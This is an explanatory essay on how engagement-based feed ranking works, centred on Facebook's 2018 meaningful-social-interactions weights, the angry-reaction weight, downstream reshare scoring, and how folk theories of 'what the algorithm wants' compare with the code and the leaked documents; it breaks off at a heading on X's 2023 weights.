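# What engagement-optimizing ranking objectives reward, compared with folk accounts of "what the algorithm wants"

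## What is a ranking objective, and what could it mean for an algorithm to want something?

A social media feed is an ordered list of posts. On the large platforms, a recommender system sets the order. It is a group of programs that collects the posts a person could see, estimates how that person will respond to each one, and sorts them. Most people call this system "the algorithm". Facebook launched its News Feed in 2006, Twitter (now X) introduced a ranked feed in 2016, and TikTok built its product around one. The older alternative is the chronological feed, which shows posts from followed accounts, newest first.

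The usual argument for ranking is that feeds contain more posts than people can read. Instagram reported that by 2016, before it began ranking posts, users were missing 70% of what was in their feeds, a figure cited in Arvind Narayanan's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2023). With that many posts, a chronological feed also leaves most of them unseen, and which ones people miss depends on when they open the app.

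People often talk about these systems as if they had wishes, saying that the algorithm wants people angry, wants creators to post every day, or wants to keep everyone scrolling. A folk account is an explanation of this kind from someone with no access to the system. Only some folk accounts describe a feed fairly well, and identifying them starts with what the software computes.

### One feed request

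Facebook (2021) explained its ranking through an invented user, Juan, who opens the app a day after his last visit. Since that visit, his friend Wei has posted a photo of a cocker spaniel, and another friend, Saanvi, has posted a video of her morning run. A Page he follows has published an article about viewing the Milky Way, and his cooking group has added four sourdough recipes.

The system first gathers the posts that Juan's friends, groups and Pages have shared with him since he last logged in. It adds some older posts that he never reached, or that he has seen but his friends have since started discussing. The average user has more than 1,000 of these candidates a day, which is too many for the most powerful models to handle quickly, so a lightweight model cuts the list to about 500.

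Neural networks then estimate how likely Juan is to take each of several actions on each remaining post, such as liking it, commenting on it or sharing it. Each estimate is a probability for one viewer, one post and one moment. The industry calls these actions engagement once the platform has recorded them. According to Narayanan, most systems predict engagement from how similar users engaged with similar posts. If Juan has engaged more with videos than with photos, the estimate for Saanvi's video comes out higher, without anyone writing a rule that he prefers runners to dogs.

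Juan now has several numbers attached to every post, and the feed needs one. Facebook multiplies each predicted probability by a weight and adds up the results:

score = (weight₁ × probability₁) + (weight₂ × probability₂) + … + (weightₖ × probabilityₖ)

Here *k* is the number of actions the system predicts. A weight is a number that sets how much an action counts, and it can be negative. The score is the ranking objective, the quantity by which the feed orders posts. It can be read as an expected number of points. If a like earns one point and a comment earns ten, the score is the number of points the post will earn from this viewer on average, assuming the predictions are right.

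Some invented numbers show how much depends on the weights.

| Action | Weight | Chance for the dog photo | Points | Chance for the running video | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Comment | 10 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.40 |
| Report | −100 | 0 | 0 | 0.001 | −0.10 |
| Score | | | 0.30 | | 0.35 |

Juan is four times as likely to like the photo as the video, yet the video ranks first. If an engineer cuts the weight on comments from 10 to 5, the scores become 0.25 for the photo and 0.15 for the video, so the photo ranks first even though neither Juan nor the posts have changed.

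Facebook points out that an action a person almost never takes adds almost nothing to this sum. A large enough weight can offset that, as the weight on reports does in the table, where the chance of a report is one in a thousand. Most of the probabilities in a real feed are small. According to Narayanan, users engage with under 1% of recommended posts on most platforms and a little over 5% on TikTok. The predictions are much better in aggregate, across millions of people, than for one person and one post, where they are poor. The effects on public debate would come from the aggregate.

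After scoring, a last pass adjusts the order for variety, so that Juan does not get several videos in a row. Meta's *Facebook Feed AI system*, a description the company updated in June 2026, gives the same outline and still mentions about 500 posts. The predictions it lists go well beyond likes and comments. They include how likely someone is to scroll past a post or to open the list of people who reacted to it, and how long they will stay on an outside website after clicking a link.

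X's default feed, For You, works similarly. X published the current code on 20 January 2026, according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026), and updated it in May. As X (2026) describes it, candidates come from followed accounts and from a search across the whole platform for posts that resemble what the viewer has engaged with before. Filters remove duplicates, old posts, and posts that come from accounts or contain keywords the viewer has muted. A transformer, the kind of neural network behind chatbots, then predicts 15 actions, including liking, replying, "dwell" (pausing on a post) and reporting. The formula is again a weighted sum, with negative weights on blocking, muting and reporting. Further steps lower the scores of authors who appear repeatedly and adjust the scores of posts from accounts the viewer does not follow.

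Once the system has picked the top posts, a visibility filter removes any that the system has marked as spam, violence or gore, among other things. This step matters for any claim about suppression because the filter is separate from the score, so even the highest-scoring post in the batch may never appear.

### How engineers choose the weights

People set the formula's weights and change them often. Twitter published an earlier version of its ranking code in March 2023 without the weights. Narayanan explained in a second essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute that Twitter stored them separately because they needed frequent adjustment, so the company had to publish them in a separate file. It had already updated that file once by the time the essay appeared.

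According to Facebook, the weights reflect surveys in which people say which interactions they find meaningful and which posts are worth their time. Many weights may well start that way, but whether a new weight is kept depends on an A/B test. Engineers give the new ranking to a randomly chosen group of users and leave a control group on the old one. In Narayanan's account, they typically compare how many people in each group open the app on a given day. If company metrics like this one improve, the change usually stays. According to another essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, companies tune their feeds for session length, engagement and return visits per day, because these represent attention that they can sell to advertisers.

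Ranking involves two loops. One runs every time somebody opens the app, and it sorts posts by predicted actions. The other runs over days or weeks, and it sorts versions of the formula by company metrics. Even a formula that contains only likes, comments and shares can therefore be the product of years of selection for daily visits.

Both can also differ from what users say they value. Facebook once surveyed people about which posts were "good for the world" or "bad for the world" and trained a model on their answers. Posts with high reach were more likely to be in the bad group. The first working version of the model demoted those posts, but people then opened the app less often, so Facebook deployed a weaker version. Narayanan treats this as an example of how timidly the company departed from engagement. In this procedure, the survey supplied a goal, and the effect on app opens limited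 how far engineers would pursue it.

Company metrics are not always commercial. Messing (2023), in *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm?*, found that Twitter's code sent its experiment platform metrics on Elon Musk's account and on lists of prominent Democrats and Republicans. Twitter had historically used that platform to decide which changes to launch. Messing argued that if Twitter required equal treatment of the two party lists before launching a change, this could have affected which safety features reached users. The code shows that Twitter collected these metrics, but not how anyone used them.

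Most A/B tests are too short to catch slow effects. In one exception, a long-running test at Facebook, extra notifications raised engagement at first but lowered it over a year. Harm to society is even harder to detect, because both groups live in the same society. Narayanan notes that if a ranking change damaged elections, users in the control group would suffer too, so the test could show no difference.

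Multiplying a post's score does not necessarily multiply its reach by the same amount, as Narayanan pointed out in the Knight First Amendment Institute essay on Twitter's 2023 code. That code multiplied the scores of paying subscribers by two to four, which many readers took to mean two to four times the reach. The effect of a higher score depends on the competing posts, and early responses to a post change the predictions for later viewers. Twitter also did not publish the trained models, so outsiders could not run them to see which posts they scored highly. Reading the formula helps, but researchers usually have to measure optimization pressure, meaning a systematic tendency of the ranking or its tuning to give more reach to posts with some property.

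### What users believe

For years many users did not know there was an algorithm to have a theory about. Eslami, Rickman and colleagues (2015), in *I always assumed that I wasn’t really that close to [her]*, interviewed 40 Facebook users from around Champaign, Illinois, chosen to roughly match the US population on gender, age, race and income. They asked each one whether an imaginary friend's public post would appear in their feed. Twenty-five of the 40 (62.5%) did not know that Facebook filtered the feed at all. They thought that if they missed a post, they had scrolled too fast or logged in too rarely.

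The researchers then showed each participant everything their friends had posted alongside what had appeared in the feed. Several had mistaken the software's filtering for their friends' behaviour. Seven had assumed that certain friends never posted, and others had believed that a friend was deliberately leaving them out, which is where the paper's title comes from. Many were angry at first, but when they could rearrange the feed themselves, they moved only 17% of the posts between "shown" and "hidden". They were less satisfied with which friends the feed showed, and moved 43% of their friends to a different category.

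The 62.5% is a weak guide to the wider population. A survey of 464 Facebook users by Rader and Gray, also from 2015, found that 75% did not think they saw everything their friends posted. *The algorithmic imaginary* (Bucher, 2016) calls the two results somewhat contradictory. The samples and the questions were very different. Asking people whether they see every post may also give them the idea of a filter, while the question about Sarah was less direct. The finding about who knew of the filter holds up better. Years of membership and number of friends made no noticeable difference in the Illinois group. The people who knew visited often, posted, changed their settings, or ran a Page and could look at its audience figures.

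In February 2016, BuzzFeed News reported that Twitter was about to replace its chronological timeline with one ranked by an algorithm, and the protest hashtag #RIPTwitter spread within hours. For *Algorithms ruin everything* (2017), DeVito, Gergle and Birnholtz collected 102,827 English-language tweets from the five days that followed. The researchers describe the report as false, although Twitter did introduce a form of ranking that year. They sorted 10,050 of the tweets by hand and trained classifiers to sort the rest. Of the hand-sorted tweets, 68% were negative and under 1% were positive.

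DeVito and colleagues define a folk theory loosely, as an informal idea that someone uses to explain what a technology does and decide how to react to it. Only 2,321 of the hand-sorted tweets contained one, and most of those were vague. Users described the algorithm in 778 tweets as an outside force that would do something unspecified to the timeline and in 713 as just the opposite of chronological order. In another 113, they predicted that Twitter would turn into Facebook or some other platform. In the remaining 717, users proposed a ranking criterion: popularity in 270, what Twitter as a company wanted people to see in 266, and what the software calculated that the user wanted in 181. The last two groups both described a feed with a goal, but they attributed the goal to different parties.

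Beliefs like these affect what people post. Between October 2014 and June 2015, Bucher searched Twitter for remarks about Facebook's algorithm, contacted 47 of the people who had made them, and held email interviews with the 25 who agreed. Michael, a musician, believed that a post without likes or comments in its first ten minutes had failed, so he chose which evenings to post and how to word his posts with that in mind. Kate, who ran a neighbourhood page for parents, said she had completely changed how she shared information to suit the algorithm. Lucas deliberately liked and commented on posts that mattered to his friends so that more people would see them. Bucher uses the term "algorithmic imaginary" for how people think about what algorithms are and should be, and what this thinking leads them to do.

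Bucher also argues that the imaginary helps to shape the algorithm itself. This is plausible because the models learn from clicks, including those people make strategically. The interviews cannot show how large the effect is, because they record what 25 people said about their own habits, and all of them had cared enough about the subject to tweet about it. DeVito (2021), in *Adaptive Folk Theorization as a Path to Algorithmic Literacy on Changing Platforms*, found that people have to keep revising their theories because the platforms keep changing.

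### What "wants" could mean

Daniel Dennett's *The Intentional Stance* (1987) offers a philosophical defence of talking about what a machine wants. It describes three ways to predict what a thing will do. We can work from its physics, or from its design, as when we expect an alarm clock to ring at the hour we set. We can also take the intentional stance, which means assuming that the thing has beliefs and goals and asking what it would do if it acted sensibly on them. People who play against a chess program do this all the time. They assume that it wants to win and can see the threat to its queen, and they play better as a result. For Dennett, having beliefs and desires means being reliably predictable in this way, whether or not there is any inner experience.

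By this standard, "the algorithm wants comments" can be a reasonable claim. It predicts that posts which draw comments will reach more people, and they will if the formula weights comments heavily. "The algorithm wants me angry" has to meet the same standard.

But an explanation can correctly predict what a feed will show and still be wrong about the cause, which matters to anyone who wants to change the feed. Narayanan gives the example of online ads that feature earwax or toenail fungus. These ads probably appear because hardly anyone clicks on any ad, so the system counts one as a success if even 0.1% of viewers click on it out of morbid curiosity. It doesn't count the people who were disgusted. Someone who thought the advertisers enjoyed disgusting people would correctly predict more of these ads, but would be wrong about the remedy, because kinder advertisers who paid for the most clicks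 would end up with much the same pictures.

Four checks help find the cause when people say an algorithm wants some property in a post, such as anger, brevity or a particular political view.

1. Does the formula contain a term for the property? Published code and leaked documents can answer this.
2. Do the learned predictions favour the property in measurement? This takes an experiment or an audit, for instance a comparison of the ranked feed with a chronological one for the same users.
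3. Do engineers tune for it? The evidence is in the metrics that decide which changes a company keeps.
4. Did a person order it? Here one needs an instruction, a witness, or code that singles somebody out.

Eslami and colleagues mention earlier research on Facebook users who blocked new mothers because they thought these women posted too many pictures of their children. The pictures were everywhere because they were popular with other users. The formula that Facebook described in 2021 has terms for actions such as likes and comments but none for babies. Its predecessor in 2010, EdgeRank, came a little closer to favouring baby photos directly, since engineers set a weight for each type of post by hand and rated photos above text. The learned predictions still favour babies, because friends reliably like and comment on a newborn's photos, and a model that has learned from this behaviour will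 give the next newborn's photos a high score.

It is less clear whether engineers tuned for baby photos. Nothing suggests that anyone at Facebook had a metric for them or that management ordered engineers to promote them. But engineers did keep changes that brought people back to the app, and if family pictures bring people back, a change that spread them would have been more likely to pass its test. The users who blocked the mothers had noticed a real pattern but blamed the wrong people for it. They could have changed the predictions directly by hiding a few of the photos, without blocking their friends.

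## What did Facebook's meaningful social interactions formula reward?

In early 2018, Facebook put a points system called meaningful social interactions, or MSI, at the centre of its News Feed. An angry reaction counted as five likes, as did a heart, and a long comment counted as thirty. People tend to remember the figure for the angry reaction, and many believe that the algorithm wanted users angry. Much of the evidence for this belief comes from Frances Haugen, a former product manager on the company's Civic Integrity team, who leaked more than 1,300 internal documents in 2021.

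### Why Facebook changed course

Comments, likes and reshares on Facebook declined through 2017. Posts in which people wrote about their own lives, which staff called "original broadcast" posts, had been declining for years despite the company's attempts to stop it. Hagey and Horwitz, in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, a Wall Street Journal article from September 2021, report that people inside the company feared users might eventually leave altogether. Facebook's teams never worked out why the numbers fell, but they concluded that the amount of video and other professional content was probably part of the problem.

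In January 2018 Mark Zuckerberg announced that Facebook's product teams would shift from helping people find relevant content to helping them have "more meaningful social interactions" (Fortune, 2018). He cited research suggesting that watching videos passively was worse for people's well-being than interacting with others, and said he expected time on Facebook to fall. According to *Bringing People Closer Together* (Mosseri, 2018), Facebook's ranking already took account of how many people reacted to, commented on or shared a post, and would now also favour posts that started conversations.

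The decline in comments got much less publicity, but staff discussed it openly among themselves. In an internal training video, one employee said the company had an "ethical duty" not to turn users into zombies with too much video, and that people would probably leave the app if it was bad for them. A feed that got friends talking to each other would have addressed both concerns, but Facebook still had to decide how to measure conversation.

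### A month to choose the weights

The News Feed team adopted meaningful interactions as its goal in November 2017 and wanted a first version by the end of the year. In a note dated 21 December, staff said they had to work out the value of a like or a comment "in a little over one month". Metz's October 2021 CNN article, *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, explains how they did it.

More than 69,000 people in five of Facebook's largest countries first answered a survey about the feedback they found meaningful to give and receive. They cared more about who responded to them than about the form of the response. Many put a low value on having their posts reshared because they saw a reshare as an exchange between the sharer and the sharer's friends.

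Staff also analysed experiments in which some posts received a few more likes and others a few more comments. They used the results to estimate how many more posts people would write after getting a given amount of feedback. Comments were valuable to Facebook partly because they kept people posting, and the company was short of posts.

Facebook could not learn from either method whether a third person would be glad to see the post. Jenna Burrell of the research institute Data & Society pointed out that the note does not mention asking people about the content of posts or of the comments under them. The survey was large, but it was about giving and receiving feedback, and Facebook used the answers to decide what everyone else would read.

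These were the main values for the first half of 2018:

| Interaction | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Emoji reaction, or reshare without added text | 5 |
| Ordinary comment | 15 |
| "Significant" comment, message or reshare | 30 |

The figure for ordinary comments comes from CBS News' *Liberals to "Moscow Mitch," conservatives to QAnon*. A comment was significant if it contained at least five different tokens (roughly, words). A message or reshare could also qualify by including a photo or video. Facebook could then multiply the total by a number based on how close the two people were. This multiplier was 0.5 for members of the same group and 0.3 for strangers.

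Facebook used these points to help order the posts in each feed, and it used their total across the platform as a company metric.

### Scoring two posts

Suppose one post is a wedding photo, and only the couple's friends respond to it. The other is a post in a town's Facebook group about a plan to close the main street to cars, and group members respond to it. The counts below are invented. The formula counts friends' interactions in full.

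| Interaction | Points each | Wedding photo | Points | Street closure | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 1 | 80 | 80 | 10 | 10 |
| Love | 5 | 20 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Angry | 5 | 0 | 0 | 12 | 60 |
| Reshare without text | 5 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 30 |
| Ordinary comment | 15 | 8 | 120 | 6 | 90 |
| Significant comment | 30 | 2 | 60 | 20 | 600 |
| Subtotal | | | 360 | | 790 |
| Closeness multiplier | | | × 1 | | × 0.5 |
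| Total | | | 360 | | 395 |

The street closure post scores higher than the wedding photo, even though it drew 54 interactions and the photo drew 110. To rank a feed, Facebook would apply the same arithmetic to the predicted chance of each interaction instead of the counts.

Removing the angry reactions takes 60 points from the street closure post before the multiplier, but it still ranks first, by 365 to 360. Halving the value of a significant comment reverses the order, because the street closure post falls to 245 points and the wedding photo only to 330. The closeness multiplier also affects the order, since the street closure post would have scored 237 and ranked second if the argument had taken place among strangers.

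The definition of a significant comment probably helped arguments as well, because it required at least five words and the formula had no term for whether an exchange was friendly. "Congratulations to you both!" has only four words, while someone explaining why the street closure will ruin local shops will easily write more than five, and so will the neighbour who disagrees.

The formula also counted comments complaining about a post toward showing more posts like it. In a December 2019 report that CBS News describes, a Facebook researcher noted that people who commented to complain did not know this. The researcher added that users had told Facebook what they wanted to see more of, and that the company had ignored them for "business reasons".

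At first, the new formula did what the business needed. Hagey and Horwitz report that in tests in August 2018, it slowed the fall in comments and mostly raised the number of people using Facebook each day. Posts from close connections were also more trustworthy, and users found them more meaningful than posts from distant acquaintances. But when data scientists surveyed users repeatedly that summer, many said the quality of their feeds had declined.

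### The angry reaction, from five likes to zero

Facebook introduced the love, haha, wow, sad and angry reactions in February 2016, and from 2017 its ranking counted each of them as five likes. Merrill and Oremus (2021) report in *Five points for anger, one for a ‘like’*, a Washington Post article based on the Haugen documents, that Facebook took these reactions as a sign that a post had made a stronger impression, because choosing an emoji takes an extra step. In public, the company said only that reactions counted "a little more than likes".

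The article's headline led many readers to think Facebook had singled out anger. Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You* objected that all five reactions had the same weight, which the article mentions early on but the headline does not. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, added that people used love far more often than angry, so love had far more influence on which posts spread. Facebook's 2020 figures show that users clicked angry 429 million times a week, love 11 billion times and like 63 billion times. With love and angry worth five points each, angry clicks would have supplied under 2% of the points from these three buttons.

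Angry reactions were much more common, relative to love reactions, on political posts. Pew Research Center (2020) collected nearly 1.3 million Facebook posts by members of the US Congress. In July 2020, love made up roughly 8% of the reactions to their posts and angry roughly 6%, a ratio of about 4 to 3, compared with about 26 to 1 across Facebook. Weighting the two reactions equally therefore gave anger much more influence over the ranking of political posts than over that of family photos.

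In an early message reproduced by Nieman Lab (2021), one employee asked, as devil's advocate, whether the weight would fill the feed with more "controversial than agreeable" posts. The employee also worried that it could let in spam, abuse and clickbait. A colleague replied that it was possible.

People also did not agree on what the angry button meant. Zuckerberg once publicly encouraged users to choose angry for things they disliked. A user who did so would have seen more such posts, because the ranking counted every reaction in a post's favour.

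Facebook cut the weight in stages:

| When | Angry | Love |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 5 | 5 |
| 2018 | 4 | 4 |
| 2020, first change | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| September 2020 | 0 | 2 |

Most of the evidence against the angry reaction dates from 2019, when Facebook's data scientists found that it was much more frequent on political and health misinformation, low-quality political news and toxic political posts. Shares and haha reactions were also more frequent on such posts, according to a memo from that November. The research did not show that the formula's weight on angry reactions had caused anyone to write these posts. The link still mattered for ranking, because a formula that adds points for something common on misinformation will tend to rank misinformation higher.

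Facebook responded slowly. In April 2019 it introduced a way to demote posts with a disproportionate share of angry reactions, although Merrill and Oremus could not establish where Facebook used it or what effect it had. In July, staff began to discuss counting several reactions the same as a like or not at all. Later that year they proposed keeping the love and sad reactions worth four likes each, because these were safer. Managers dropped the plan for a worldwide change at the last minute. A staff member later wrote that the "voice of caution" had won by refusing to distinguish between emotions. Someone also proposed removing the angry button, but others defended anger as a core human emotion that protest movements against corrupt governments might need.

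By 2020 Facebook had also found that people consistently disliked getting angry reactions on their own posts, whether from friends or strangers. Staff considered giving the angry reaction a weight of 0 or 0.5. Metz reports that they asked the communications department which would be easier to defend in public, and settled on 0.

After the change, users saw less misinformation, disturbing content and graphic violence, and they were as active on Facebook as before. Merrill and Oremus do not give the size of these reductions. The same round of changes raised the weights of love and sad reactions to two likes each and stopped counting single-character comments, so removing the angry reaction's weight, which had been above zero for three years, may not explain all of the reductions. Still, the result is evidence against the idea that Facebook needed anger to keep people active.

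Other weights were much larger. Facebook tended to set high weights for new features it wanted people to adopt, and the weight for live video could reach 600. Staff partly blamed this for the very rapid spread of several low-quality videos, and Facebook capped the weight at 60 after the riot at the US Capitol on 6 January 2021.

Large scores also weakened Facebook's penalties. In 2019 a data scientist discovered that scores had no upper limit. An average post scored a few hundred, but a few posts scored as much as a billion. Facebook's systems could halve the score of a post they classified as harmful, but a post cut from a billion points to half a billion would still appear at the top of the feed.

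### Downstream MSI

The terms discussed so far concern how people respond to the post in front of them. Facebook also added points to raise a post in someone's feed if it predicted that other people would comment on or share the post as it passed along a chain of reshares. Staff called this downstream MSI.

Suppose that Ana has a 20% chance of liking a post, which adds 0.2 points, and a 2% chance of resharing it. If her reshare would lead to ten long comments further along the chain, at 30 points each, these add 0.02 × 10 × 30, or 6 points. If the comments all come from strangers, the 0.3 multiplier reduces this to 1.8 points, which is still nine times as much as her own like adds. This example is simplified and its numbers are invented, but it shows how a post could rank high in Ana's feed because strangers would comment on it.

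Facebook's researchers had found misinformation, toxicity and violent content to be "inordinately prevalent among reshares". In April 2019 one data scientist proposed limiting "deep reshares", meaning posts that reach people who are neither friends nor followers of the original author. Harmful posts could go viral this way before Facebook caught them.

Staff later tested reducing the role of downstream MSI for civic and health posts. Early results showed that this helped reduce the spread of false content, and Facebook made the change for both categories in spring 2020. Anna Stepanov, who led the team working on these problems, then asked Zuckerberg about extending the change to other kinds of posts. According to her memo afterwards, he was open to testing the idea but would not launch it "if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact".

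This is the clearest case in the documents of the two loops working against each other. One team had found a term in the ranking that spread false posts. The company metric that would decide whether the team could remove it was made up of comments, reactions and reshares, which the term increased. Removing the term could therefore fail the test because it would reduce this activity, even if it also slowed the spread of false posts.

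Limiting the change to civic and health posts also meant relying on software to recognise them, and in many countries the software missed a lot of them. Facebook's *Big Levers Ranking Experiment*, an undated internal announcement, describes a plan to remove the downstream sharing term from all posts in most of the countries that the company considered most at risk of violence, excluding the United States. The team would compare this with slowing posts that were moving quickly along a reshare chain, and with demoting posts that had already gone through two or more reshares.

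The experiment would run for a month. Each of the three changes would be tested on 1% of users, and another 1% would serve as the control group. The team planned to measure inflammatory content, misinformation, MSI and the number of visits. It liked the changes partly because they did not require Facebook to judge individual posts, which made them easier to defend. A colleague asked whether the link between long reshare chains and misinformation held outside the United States, since the data in the announcement were American. A team member answered that demoting posts with long reshare chains had already reduced inflammatory content in Sri Lanka and Ethiopia.

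The announcement describes the plan but gives no results. By August 2021, Facebook was expanding tests that put less weight on how likely someone was to comment on or share political posts. Lars Backstrom, the vice president who oversaw News Feed ranking, told the Journal that the downsides of engagement-based metrics outweighed the benefits for sensitive subjects like politics.

### Research on division and extremist groups

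Some of the most quoted internal research became public before Haugen's leak. *Facebook Executives Shut Down Efforts to Make the Site Less Divisive* (Horwitz and Seetharaman, 2020) describes a 2018 presentation to senior executives that included the sentence "Our algorithms exploit the human brain's attraction to divisiveness". The presenters warned that if Facebook did nothing, it would feed people more and more divisive content to gain their attention and time.

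The slide is strong evidence of what one team at Facebook believed and told its executives, but weaker evidence of the size of the effect, because it gives a conclusion without the measurements behind it. The team also described the effect as a by-product of algorithms that optimized for attention, which divisive posts were good at getting.

Other research from the same period suggests how this could happen even if no one preferred divisive posts. A person who likes, shares or comments on 1,500 posts has much more influence on an engagement-based ranking than someone who interacts with 15. Facebook found that its hyperactive accounts were far more partisan than average. Some were on the site for up to 20 hours a day, suggesting they were bots or people working in shifts. The ranking could therefore reflect what people wanted while giving most of the weight to a small, unusual group of them.

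Carlos Gomez Uribe, who led the News Feed's integrity team, backed a proposal called Sparing Sharing, which would have reduced the spread of posts that hyperactive users disproportionately favoured. It would have most affected posts popular with the far left and far right. Joel Kaplan, Facebook's policy chief, worried about its effect on publishers who simply had enthusiastic followers. According to people briefed on the meeting, Zuckerberg approved the proposal with its weight cut by 80% and asked staff not to bring him something like it again.

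A separate team, Common Ground, worked on ways to make conversations less hostile and described some of its ideas as "antigrowth". One idea was to move an argument about vaccines in a parenting group into a temporary subgroup. Facebook later disbanded the team. Kaplan said he and other executives had approved some changes meant to improve political discussion, and had wanted the side effects of other changes examined more rigorously.

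In November 2018, after BuzzFeed had complained that the new formula rewarded divisive posts, a researcher found that links to BuzzFeed articles got more clicks when they drew more negative comments. The same was true of 13 other popular publishers and sites. The argument in the comments could have attracted the clicks, or a headline could have provoked both the clicks and the comments. The researcher's comparison does not separate the two explanations, but in either case a formula that rewarded comments and clicks would favour the article. Several European political parties also complained that the formula rewarded divisive posts.

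Facebook's group recommendations were a separate system from the meaningful social interactions formula. In a 2016 presentation, the Facebook researcher Monica Lee reported extremist content in more than a third of large German political groups on the site. According to the presentation, "64% of all extremist group joins are due to our recommendation tools". Most of these joins came from two features that suggested groups, "Groups You Should Join" and "Discover".

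The MSI formula did not exist in 2016, and the News Feed did not make these suggestions. The 64% is a share of the joins, not of the groups Facebook recommended, and some of the people who joined might have found the groups anyway by searching. Even so, the figure is evidence that Facebook's recommendations helped extremist groups grow, as Lee concluded.

Facebook's researchers also created three test accounts in 2019, which interacted only with content its algorithms recommended. Within days, an account for an invented American liberal was getting "Moscow Mitch" memes about the Republican senator Mitch McConnell. An account for an invented conservative moved towards the QAnon conspiracy theory, and one in India filled with violent images about the border conflict with Pakistan. Real people ignore most recommendations and also see their friends' posts, so the test shows where the recommendations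 could lead more than where they usually did. Facebook told CBS News that the conservative account had helped it decide to remove QAnon from the platform.

### Facebook's defence

Facebook answers the charge about anger by saying that MSI was meant to do the opposite. *Our Position on Polarization and Elections*, an October 2021 memo to Facebook staff, says the company wanted people to see more from their friends, their family and the groups they belonged to. Its own research and outside studies had linked meaningful contact with these people to better well-being. The closeness multipliers support this account, since a company that only wanted as many arguments as possible would have had no reason to discount comments between strangers by 70%.

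A Facebook spokeswoman told CNN that MSI was not a "sea change", because the ranking had already counted likes, comments and shares. She said Facebook ran three tests with different strengths of the formula before launch and kept revising it afterwards in response to research and feedback.

In the memo, Facebook acknowledges that the change had a downside. Everyone has "a rogue uncle" or an old classmate with extreme views, and a feed with more posts from people you know will include more of theirs. Some of the unpleasantness in the feed after 2018 would have come from showing users more posts from friends and family, even if the formula's weights had been perfect.

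Facebook's strongest argument is that polarization, the growing hostility between political camps, began in the United States decades before social media and has fallen in a number of countries where people use Facebook heavily. If Facebook were the main cause, polarization should have risen in those countries too. Divisive posts and misinformation also spread on messaging apps such as WhatsApp and iMessage, which have no ranked feed. Facebook adds in *Extremism is bad for our business* (2021) that political content was only 6% of what people saw at the height of the 2020 US election campaign. Clegg later cited experiments from that election to support the same position in *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* (2023).

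Facebook also disputed the claim that it had ignored its own research. In *Investments to Fight Polarization*, written the day after the Journal's article on divisiveness, Rosen (2020) argued that the newspaper had picked out a couple of rejected projects and left out dozens of changes that the research had informed. Facebook had reduced clickbait, demoted posts that fact-checkers rated false and stopped recommending groups that repeatedly broke its rules, sometimes at the expense of revenue. By the time of the 2021 memo, it had also permanently stopped recommending political groups.

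These are good reasons to reject the claim that a formula at Facebook divided America. Facebook's own researchers made the narrower claim that the ranking gave extra reach to hostile and misleading posts. Decades of polarization before 2004 do not bear on that claim, and neither does misinformation on WhatsApp, because a post that can spread without ranking can spread further with it. The claim can be tested by changing a weight in the formula and seeing what happens to the feed. Facebook did this with the weights for the angry reaction and downstream MSI, and misinformation fell both times.

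The defence of the company's intentions is stronger. In the newspapers' accounts of the documents, nobody at Facebook asks for more anger. The five-point weight began as a guess about emojis in general, and the company gave long comments 30 points because it wanted to keep people posting. From 2019 onwards, though, executives turned down or weakened several proposals to reduce the formula's side effects, and kept parts of it that they knew were helping anger to spread.

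### What the leaked documents can establish

Haugen worked on civic integrity, a job concerned with what goes wrong on the platform, so a collection from that part of the company will contain more about failures than successes. Journalists then chose the most newsworthy documents. Cameron, Wodinsky and colleagues published many of the documents at Gizmodo, in *Read the Facebook Papers for Yourself*, after a committee of outside experts had removed private and sensitive details. Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin explain in *Here’s What the Facebook Papers Say About the Ranking Algorithms* that Gizmodo left out the first and third parts of a series of notes on the MSI metric because they contained sensitive information about the company.

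The documents are good evidence of particular weights, what employees warned about, and the reasons they gave each other for a decision. The details are less certain. Metz reports that saying you will attend an event earned 15 points, while Hagey and Horwitz report 30. CBS News describes a January 2020 memo that lowers the angry reaction from five points to 1.5, but Merrill and Oremus report that it had already fallen to four in 2018. The reports may be based on notes about different versions of the formula, or one may describe the company metric and another the ranking.

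Many of the documents are also proposals, or employees' comments on each other's posts. Facebook's staff disagreed about ranking. A 2018 presentation called "Is Ranking Good?" answers "Probably", and other employees argued with its author in the comments. A quotation from such a document shows only that someone at Facebook held a view. Showing that the view was right, or that the company acted on it, requires a test result or a launched change.

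### Facebook's ranking since then

Facebook no longer uses the 2018 point values. Its support for MSI depended on whether it improved company metrics, and that support began to weaken within months of the launch. In April 2018 staff found that MSI was reducing the number of daily Android users in India, and by the end of September they had identified 11 countries where the company used a mix of MSI and more video. In early 2019 the ranking team concluded that optimizing for MSI no longer increased the number of visits, and that better ranking of public content would do more.

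In February 2021, Facebook also began to show less political content to a small share of users in the United States and Canada as a test, which it extended to other countries later that year. *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (2025) examines how users' reactions to news outlets' posts changed over this period and concludes that news became less visible. Earlier research had mostly looked at the changes of 2018 and 2020, and had left open whether Facebook's later changes affected only the untrustworthy outlets it first targeted or news in general.

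Meta, as the company has been called since late 2021, now publishes more about its ranking than it did in 2018. In *How AI Influences What You See on Facebook and Instagram* (2023), it released lists of the types of signals and predictions behind the feed and indicated how often the system uses them. These frequencies don't show how many points a comment earns, so the lists cannot replace the table of weights from 2018.

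Meta's June 2026 description of its feed ranking covers posts from the people, Pages and groups a user follows. A separate system ranks recommended posts from everyone else. Meta notes that the models and signals change frequently. It also says that a post will appear lower in the feed if many people respond to it negatively. In 2019, its staff could not get approval for this distinction between negative and other responses.

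According to Meta's *Facebook Feed Recommendations AI system*, Facebook's recommendation models predict which public posts a person will find most relevant and valuable, using signals such as how that person has engaged with similar content. The feed still learns from engagement, but more of its posts can now come from people the viewer has never met. Under the 2018 scale, an interaction with a stranger's post would have counted at a rate of 0.3.

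## What does X's published ranking code reward, and do users read it correctly?

Most of what outsiders know about Facebook's point values comes from leaked documents. Twitter published its own weights in spring 2023, and did so again as X on 13 August 2026, so anyone can look up whether X's formula has a term for anger, links or bookmarks. But within a day of the August release, users were wrongly telling each other that one report cancels 468 likes, a claim based on two weights that do appear in the code.

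### The 2023 weights

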